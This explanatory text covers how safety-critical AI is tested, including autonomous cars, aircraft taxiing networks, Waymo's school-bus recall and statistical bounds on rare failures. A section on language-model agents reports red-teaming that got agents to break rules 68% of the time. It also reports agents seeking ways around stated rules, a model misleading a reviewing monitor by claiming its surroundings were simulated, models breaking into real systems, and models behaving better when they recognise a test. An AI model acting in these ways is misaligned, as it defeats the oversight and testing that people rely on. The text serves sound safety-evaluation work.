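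Testers also have to turn a value such as "heavy rain" into a number. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that first chooses combinations of values, then draws specific numbers from each range, often according to how common they are in reality. It then groups similar hazardous scenarios and keeps one representative of each group. Favoring common numbers makes the tests realistic but can leave out the extreme end of a range, where the system may fail.

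*WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage as a weighted average of the share of single values and the share of pairs of values that a set of driving tests contains. With equal weights, a set that covers 90% of the values but only 30% of the pairs scores 60%, so testers should look at the two figures separately. The measure also takes into account how a scenario turned out and whether it is valid as evidence, so many physically impossible scenes do not count as thorough testing.

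Having several automated cars on one road further multiplies the combinations. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser that favours scenarios with many different interactions but keeps them as simple as possible, so that the cause of a failure is easier to find. Tests with a single automated car could not have revealed how Waymo's cars would block one another during the San Francisco power cut.

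### Falsification at a pedestrian crossing

Falsification is a search for a scenario that violates a safety requirement. It calculates a safety margin for each run, rather than recording only whether the run passed, and uses that margin to choose the next run.

Suppose a simulated car approaches a crossing at 12 m/s (43 km/h) at dusk. A woman steps out from behind a parked van when the car is 24 metres away. She walks three metres to reach the car's path and two more to leave it. The testers vary her walking speed. The margin is the time between the car's arrival and the nearest moment when she is in its path, ignoring the car's length. It is negative if the car arrives while she is there.

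| Run | Walking speed | Time in the car's path | Car arrives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m/s | 3.0 to 5.0 s | 2.0 s | +1.0 s |
| 2 | 1.2 m/s | 2.5 to 4.2 s | 2.0 s | +0.5 s |
| 3 | 1.4 m/s | 2.1 to 3.6 s | 2.0 s | +0.1 s |
| 4 | 1.6 m/s | 1.9 to 3.1 s | 2.0 s | −0.1 s |

The first three runs pass, but the shrinking margin shows which direction to search in, and the fourth run ends in a collision. Testing only the extremes would have missed this collision, because a woman running at 3 m/s leaves the car's path 0.3 seconds before the car arrives.

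The engineers then check whether the car could have avoided the collision. The software took 1.5 seconds to recognise her and the brakes took another 0.5 seconds to respond, so the car covered all 24 metres without slowing down. If the software had recognised her in 0.3 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the car after 21.6 metres. The slow recognition is therefore a fault worth correcting. If she had stepped out 15 metres ahead, the car could not have stopped in time even if the software had recognised her instantly, so it should have approached the van more slowly.

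In further runs at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the car hits her if she steps out when it is anywhere from 22.5 to 33.7 metres away. The weakness is therefore broad rather than limited to one exact distance.

With more factors, the search can get stuck where every small change raises the margin, even though a collision exists elsewhere, so testers start it from several points. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns against trying only the most difficult tasks and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are. Testers using related methods assume that failures cluster, so after the system passes a test, they try a quite different one.

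### Searches on taxiing aircraft

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe falsification with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit. They applied it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline.

The testers first wrote a short program that defined the conditions to search. The time ranged from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and it rained in a third of the scenes. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. The toolkit picked conditions, ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane and measured how close the aircraft came to breaking a requirement. One requirement might be that the aircraft must not stray more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for longer than ten time steps. Because the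 search varies the weather and the aircraft's position rather than individual pixels, an engineer can understand every failure it finds.

The search found failures with several causes. Retraining the network on synthetic images removed several but not all of them and improved its overall performance.

In a similar system, He and Schumann used their tool, SYSAI, to look for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. SYSAI builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next run, often near that boundary. Choosing runs well matters because each takes three minutes, so only 240 fit in a 12-hour night. They compared two networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was to one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors when it was far to the other side. In the complete system, both kept the aircraft on course well enough, because the steering controller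 tolerated their errors. Testing only the networks would have overstated the danger, while testing only the complete system would have missed errors that a different controller might not tolerate.

Both searches took place in X-Plane, so they do not show whether the same failures would occur on a real runway. A simulator can produce false failures, for instance if it draws shadows badly and the network has never seen such shadows. Engineers can detect these by repeating a sample of the failures on a closed track with the real cameras and brakes. They cannot use this method to find real failures that the simulator leaves out, because they have no simulated failure to repeat.

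### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely ways a system can fail, whereas falsification may find a collision that would require a very unlikely series of events. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that adaptive stress testing treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. A learning program, called the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each step, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's next movement. It earns reward for causing a failure, and more if the disturbances were likely. Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision.

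At the crossing, suppose two series of events lead to a collision. In the first, the camera misses the woman in five frames in a row. In the second, it misses her in two frames and she turns back halfway, which has a probability of 0.02. If the camera misses her in 10% of frames, independently, the probabilities are as follows:

- Five missed frames: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001
- Two missed frames and turning back: 0.1² × 0.02 = 0.0002

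The adversary would choose the second, which is 20 times as likely. But missed frames are rarely independent. If the camera has an 80% chance of missing her again after each miss, the probabilities become 0.041 and 0.0016, making the first about 26 times as likely as the second. The method therefore ranks failures correctly only if the testers have a good model of how often disturbances occur and how they depend on one another.

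### Harmless changes and neuron coverage

Metamorphic tests change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer stays the same. They require neither the labelled examples used in ordinary accuracy tests nor the measurable requirement used in falsification. For example, a pedestrian detector should still find someone after a slight change in brightness, and an invoice agent should reach the same decision if the supplier's name changes.

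Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 940 of 1,000 unlabelled images. After testers darken the images slightly, it finds no pedestrian in 45 of those 940 images and finds a pedestrian in 15 of the others. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of these 60 cases, so testers can find errors without labelling the images. The test misses any error that the detector makes on both versions of an image. The change must also leave pedestrians visible. Dense fog can hide a person completely, and a detector that then finds nobody has not made an avoidable mistake.

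DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, tested three networks from a self-driving competition by adding effects such as rain, fog and blur to images. It compared the networks' steering angles before and after the changes and found thousands of inconsistencies, all on altered images rather than in real driving.

DeepTest also tried to maximize neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that at least one test activates. DeepXplore, another testing tool, introduced this measure in 2017 by analogy with ordinary software testing, where running every line of code is a sensible minimum. The analogy is weak because a line of code that never ran may contain a bug, whereas a unit in a network usually contributes to many answers and can be active in both right and wrong ones. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage exposed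 fewer defects and looked less natural. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set is thorough.

### Near-misses in operating logs

Fleet records contain situations that no tester would think to invent. In October 2025, Waymo's driverless cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a situation that occurs once in a million miles would appear in the records about twice a week.

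Engineers search driving logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, a remote assistant's intervention or a short time to collision (1.5 seconds for a car 12 metres behind another and closing at 8 m/s). They then rebuild the event in a simulator and vary it, perhaps by making the car in front brake a little harder, because the original event may have ended well only by luck.

This search finds only events that match its criteria. For example, a car might illegally pass a school bus with its stop arm out without braking hard or nearly hitting anything. Engineers would find this error only if they also searched for traffic violations.

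### Testing language models and agents

People who test language models can't list the conditions as neatly as pilots can, because a user may type anything. In red-teaming, testers act as hostile or careless users and try to make the system break its rules. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that staff at Scale AI, a company that sells such tests, first write down about 15 categories of harm, with examples of good, bad and borderline answers in each. They then test the system with automated prompts, followed by several rounds with human testers.

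The testers also watch for partial failures. An agent may give a general answer when it should have refused, or it may mention a rule in its written reasoning and then look for a way around it. Like the shrinking margin at the crossing, these signs show testers where to probe further.

In a recent project for a professional services firm, Scale's human testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time during a task with several turns. This shows that the agents were not ready for determined opponents. The 68% rate is not what to expect from ordinary customers, because the testers were trying to cause failures. Scale also has an interest in showing that agents need testing.

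Automated test generation can cover more cases. One language model writes variations of a task, the agent attempts them in a sandbox, and another model grades the results while people check a sample. The results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Claude Code's auto mode did badly on the vague requests in the stress test that BestHub summarised, while the planted instructions in Trajectory Labs' test hardly ever worked against Anthropic's latest models, so a good result on one test was no reason to skip the other.

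Short tests can also miss failures that build up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. Long-task tests therefore let an agent work through a whole job, then check its final answer and every file, account and message it changed. These tests are riskier than short ones if the sandbox is misconfigured, as Anthropic's was.

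### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo found one of its most serious edge cases only after deployment, when its 20 August 2025 software release led some cars to drive on past school buses that still had their stop arms out.

According to NHTSA's recall report, the first known case occurred on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. Waymo's monitoring detected that a car had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. A media report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same day, possibly in the same event. According to NHTSA, that car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and along its other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

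On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. All affected cars had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and knew of no collisions. On 2 December it decided on a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

Violations continued in Austin, where the school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo was still installing them until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, a district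 official told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district had documented 23 in all by late January.

A test with real buses can evidently miss the problem too. If one encounter in a thousand goes wrong, a hundred trials will usually find nothing. The test also has to include everything that determines what the car does. In the 12 January pass that the NTSB described, a remote assistant made the mistake, so correcting the August fault could not have prevented it.

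On behalf of its pupils, the district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA asked by e-mail on 24 November whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to a district spokesperson quoted in CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's safety chief said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and did better than human drivers.

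On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's correction had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That suggests an improvement, but schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure. NHTSA had asked for the number of such encounters for each car, along with all of Waymo's related tests and simulations, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

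### What to do with a found case

Engineers first try to correct the system, either by changing its code or by retraining it on similar cases. That can take months. If the system is in use in the meantime, they can narrow its operating envelope. Waymo did so on the day of the flood incident in April 2026, but it was still working on the final correction when it reported the recall to NHTSA in May. In Austin, Waymo could have done the same by accepting the district's hours, but it would have lost more than eight hours of service every school day.

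A monitor rule can take less work. For example, a rule could keep the car still while it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the rest of the software or a remote assistant proposes. Such a rule would probably have prevented the January pass and the passes that the August release caused, provided the car recognised the arm. If the car was unsure, it could wait for a second remote assistant to confirm the first one's answer.

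Engineers can also derive monitors from the tests. Torfah and colleagues cut simulated runs into short segments and label each by whether the aircraft strays from the centreline soon afterwards. A learning algorithm then finds the conditions that predict straying. For example, a short patch of skid marks may be harmless, but a long stretch should make the monitor hand control to a person. The monitor can use the weather and time of day instead of the camera images, which the network may be misreading.

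Finally, the case becomes a permanent test that every new release must pass. The test should specify the required outcome, such as staying put until the stop arm folds in. It should also include variations, such as a range of walking speeds and distances for the crossing. Some of these should be hidden from the developers, who may otherwise correct the system for one exact scene. The whole collection of tests has to run after every change, because the feature that made Waymo's cars move on for buses caused no such trouble until the company changed a different part of the software.

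## What tests can show about rare errors

When a search for edge cases stops finding failures, developers still have to estimate how often the system will fail in use. A long record without failures is good evidence, but it shows less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

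(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system has a small probability p of failing on each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is about e^(−pn). This equals 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one failure in n trials more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures occur, and call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100, and 30,000 support a claim of at most one in 10,000. Sixty successful stop drills support only a claim that the stop fails at most 5% of the time.

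The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. One failure in the trials raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs at the same crossing in the same light provide much less evidence than a thousand different trips.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, apply this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Stronger claims need more miles, and claims about commoner events need fewer:

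| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. In Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and over 500 years to cover 11 billion.

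By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, the largest such record in the United States. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's smallest figure, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Counting that death alone, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and lowering it to 1.09 would take 435 million miles in total.

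The national rate is also an awkward benchmark because it covers motorways, country roads and snow, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a death in a crash between a Waymo car and another vehicle counts fully against Waymo's miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report a separate result for deaths.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Even the upper bound on the rate calculated from three such crashes, 0.029 per million miles, is less than a seventh of the human rate. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, but a fault that rarely causes a crash and usually kills someone when it does would hardly show in these figures.

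### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Testers can estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer runs if they simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use and then correct for the difference. In this method, called importance sampling, a failure under conditions x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, where p(x) is the probability of those conditions in real use and q(x) is their probability in the test.

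Take a car that meets heavy rain on one trip in 1,000 and fails on 5% of those trips. Among 10,000 trips simulated at random, about ten would have heavy rain, and the testers would probably see no failure at all. Instead, they simulate 5,000 trips in heavy rain and 5,000 in other weather:

| | Heavy rain | Other weather |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real trips, p | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of simulated trips, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
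| Weight of one failure, p/q | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures | 250 | 0 |
| Weighted failures | 0.5 | 0 |

A weighted total of half a failure in 10,000 trips gives a rate of one in 20,000, the correct figure for rain. At that rate, random simulation would need about five million trips to produce 250 failures.

But suppose the car also fails when it meets a towed vehicle, which happens on one trip in 20,000 in any weather. The true failure rate is then twice the estimate, yet there is a 78% chance that none of the 5,000 trips in other weather includes such a vehicle. If one does, that single failure counts almost double and makes the estimate five times as high. If the simulator has no towed vehicles, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

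A wrong weight causes a similar error. If heavy rain falls on one trip in 200 rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the car fails in the rain on one trip in 4,000, which is five times the estimated rate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues taught simulated drivers when to make a dangerous move near the car under test. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. Weighting the results to correct for these extra crashes gave an estimated crash rate that agreed with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, including tests of a real car on a track surrounded by virtual traffic, Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to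 100,000 times.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) reported finding 2 to 20 times as many rare events as random simulation. It also warned of numerical instability when a scenario has many variables, because each run's weight is then a product of many ratios and a few runs can dominate the result.

Feng and colleagues' comparison shows that their shortcut gives the same answer as a much longer simulation, but not that the simulated traffic contains every kind of crash that happens on real roads. One version of their training made the car crash more and more often while the weighted estimate came out too low, so a test that produces many crashes can still understate the risk.

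### When the system or its surroundings change

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. Waymo says that splitting the total by release would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that most of the miles are recent. The combined total is a fair way to judge the service as a whole, but it gives little evidence about a release that went out yesterday. The release that led cars to pass school buses in 2025 came after a long and mostly good record. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the fleet added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single release would have to run unchanged for more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles without a death.

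A record from one place may not hold in another. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own data through June 2026 show 84% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in Austin, so the earlier figure may reflect minor crashes or a small number of miles. Either way, the average over all cities was a poor guide to Austin, and it would be a worse guide to a city with snowy winters, because none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

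New users can have the same effect as new roads. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000 from its present users. If a new group makes 10% of all requests and gets a dangerous answer to one in 1,000, the overall rate rises about 11-fold, although the model hasn't changed.

Testers can still use some old evidence. If only the frequency of conditions has changed, they can reweight their results. In a city with heavy rain on one trip in 100, the rain failures in the example would rise to one trip in 2,000, provided the car still fails on 5% of rainy trips. But results from dry roads can't be reweighted to cover snow. Brake tests remain valid for a car with the same brakes, tyres and weight, whatever its software. Evidence about an unchanged piece of software is less reliable, because the software's behaviour depends on the input it gets from other software. Waymo's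 older feature for yielding to buses caused problems for this reason.

### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

If separate safeguards fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates instead of testing directly for very rare failures. Showing that a monitor misses at most one danger in 100 takes 300 trials without a miss. If the misses of two such monitors were independent, together they would miss at most one danger in 10,000, and showing that directly would take 30,000 trials without a miss.

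Now let a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as a low sun that blinds the camera both monitors use. The shared cause makes both miss in one case in 1,000. Each also misses nine cases in 1,000 for reasons of its own, and the chance that these coincide is 0.009². Together they miss

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or roughly one danger in 930. That is almost 11 times as many as the multiplication suggested. A third monitor on the same camera would barely help, because the misses due to the sun would remain.

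The errors of real safeguards can be nearly independent or clearly linked. For the runway detector, multiplying the shares of errors that each of the three monitors missed gives a predicted residual hazard of 0.100, close to the measured 0.105. In Anthropic's study of command approvals, human testers stopped 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, but they stopped only six. The commands that the classifier missed apparently also looked harmless to people.

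Failures can share a cause that lies outside the monitors. Two programs may use the same power supply, clock, map or training data, or their developers may share a mistaken idea of what a pedestrian looks like. The San Francisco power cut was a shared cause because it made many Waymo cars need the same human check at once.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and watch what else stops working. They might cover a camera, delay a clock, corrupt a map or disconnect a log server. If two monitors are independent, a fault that causes one to miss dangers should not change the other's miss rate.

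To test the two monitors above, the team points a bright lamp at the camera and stages 30 dangerous situations, which is much quicker than waiting for both monitors to fail by chance. If the second monitor catches all 30, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on its miss rate under glare. Catching 300 out of 300 would lower the bound to 1%. If the monitor misses most of the 30, the team has found the shared cause within an afternoon and can switch one monitor from the camera to radar.

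Testers can inject false information when testing software agents. In the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which misled Anthropic's reviewing model. Two reviewers that read the same reasoning could both be misled. Testers could test for this weakness beforehand by writing a false reassurance into an agent's record and counting how many monitors accept it.

Fault injection finds only the links between failures that someone thinks to test. Thirty successful tests under glare provide no evidence about how the system would handle fog, or a software update that disables both monitors at once.

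### Rare answers from language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. If a model has one chance in a million of answering harmfully and receives a million such requests a day, it will give one harmful answer a day on average.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five fairly small models 313 openly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Drawing more answers also changed which models looked safer.

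Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that responds harmfully more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

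The weights are more reliable here than for cars, because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text, while the frequency of a traffic situation has to be estimated from incomplete records. But the altered copy must be able to produce every harmful answer the original could give. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually leave that kind out. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

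Another model judges which answers are harmful, and its mistakes matter more as harmful answers become rarer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would make the rate look 11 times as high. If the judge overlooks one type of harm, the measured rate would leave it out.

The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had each request reworded 25 times without any attempt to trick the model. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to other requests on the same topic.

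Developers can instead measure many requests and extrapolate to the worst one they should expect in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest probabilities of an unwanted response in a test set grow predictably with the number of requests. They forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Angell and colleagues used a similar method to forecast accurately, from 30% of their reworded requests, the worst risks in the rest. Both groups came from the same set of requests, however, and real users may ask for things that neither group contains.

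### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and ordinary statistics can't correct for this. If an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a dangerous action, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous actions is normally one in 10,000. But if it recognised 90% of the tasks as tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 3,000 tasks are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to one in 1,000. If it recognised 99%, the bound is one in 100, and if it recognised all of them, the tests give no bound.

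Testers seldom know this share. They can count how often a model writes that it is in a test, but it may recognise a test without saying so. A model can also be wrong, as Mythos 5 was when it wrote that real systems were simulated. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 of the test runs the company first searched. A model that behaves worse when it believes nothing is real could be dangerous whenever ordinary work looks artificial to it.

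One remedy is to build tests from real tasks, keeping the original files and ordinary mistakes. Another is to vary the signs that the situation is a test and see whether the system's behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers can also compare the rate of problems in tests with the rate in records of actual use.

### Failure rates too low to test

Showing that a component meets commercial aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete those hours, and any important change to the design would weaken the evidence. Simulation is faster, but its results depend on how accurately it represents the real world. Testing alone therefore can't establish such a low failure rate for a learned component. Kalra and Paddock reach the same conclusion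 about using test-driving to establish the rate of road deaths, and warn that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

Evidence from a system's design can supplement testing by ruling out some failures without any trials. If an agent's account has no permission to release payments, engineers don't need 300 million error-free tasks to show that it won't release one, but they should check that the permission really is missing. A verified fallback controller gives similar assurance as long as the assumptions behind its verification hold.

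Evidence about a system's design can also make a test result more informative. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million trials, and think there is a 10% chance that a design flaw makes it fail once in 100,000. After 300,000 clean trials, the probability of the flaw drops from 10% to about 0.6%, because a flawed system would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all. The expected failure rate is then about one in six million, while the rule of three alone gives an upper bound of one in 100,000.

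The weak point is the initial 90%, which the trials don't justify. The calculation also considers only two possibilities. A flaw that nobody listed, with a failure rate of one in a million, would have a 74% chance of causing no failures in the 300,000 trials.

Staged release limits the harm such a flaw can do. Suppose a developer makes each stage no larger than all the clean use so far. After a million clean tasks, the upper bound is three failures per million, so the next million tasks should bring no more than three failures on average. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Waymo judges each release beforehand using a safety case, a written argument with supporting evidence. It then uses road data to check whether that process works.

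This approach requires the developer to notice the failures. Waymo's monitoring recorded the school-bus fault early, but the correction took another eight weeks to reach every car. A smaller first stage would have exposed fewer children in the meantime. Drift tests can detect a rise in the error rate, but only once there are errors to count. If a single failure would be catastrophic, three expected failures are far too many, and the developer has to either rely on limits that make the failure impossible or keep the system out of that use.
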